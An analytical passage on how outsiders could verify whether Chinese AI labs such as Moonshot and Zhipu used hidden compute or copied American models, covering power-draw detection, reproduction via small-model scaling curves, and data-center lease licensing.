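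Analysts can confirm a large cluster from its power use, but not a small one. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan would draw roughly 20 to 30 megawatts, which is noticeable. The 2,000 B200s that could complete K3's assumed run in under five months would need only about 3 or 4 megawatts, which could easily go unnoticed on a large campus. Analysts also can't tell from steady power use whether a cluster is training a model or running a busy video app.

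Uneven abilities may suggest that a model was trained by copying from others, but there are other possible explanations. The Decoder raises the possibility that Moonshot's K3 did poorly at developing cyber exploits because Moonshot had copied from models that would not share that skill. Moonshot may also have spent less effort on it. According to CAISI, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the cyber ability of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so not all Chinese models are weak in this area.

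Outsiders can also try to reproduce a result. If an independent team uses the published design and about the stated compute and gets a similar model, the lab didn't need hidden compute for its final run. A team can also learn something without repeating the full run, by training several much smaller models, measuring how quickly they improve with size, and checking whether the released model fits the same curve. If the released model performs far better than the curve predicts, that would point to a false token count or to better data than the lab described.

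A failed reproduction is harder to interpret, because the team might lack the original lab's data, its engineering skill or the answers that lab took from a rival. And a success wouldn't reveal how many experiments the original lab needed to find the design.

The delays to K4 and GLM-5.5 do not cleanly separate the effect of hidden compute from the effect of copying American models, because American companies were also improving their defenses against copying when Washington restricted rentals. A lab that lost its foreign chips but still had access to American models, or the reverse, would provide the cleanest test.

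Better lease data may arrive sooner, because existing data centers with large Chinese customers need licenses by February 2027, and the Commerce Department should learn from their applications who has been using the chips. If officials released how many chips each lab used and when, analysts could replace the national multiplier of 2.1 with a measured one for Moonshot or ByteDance.
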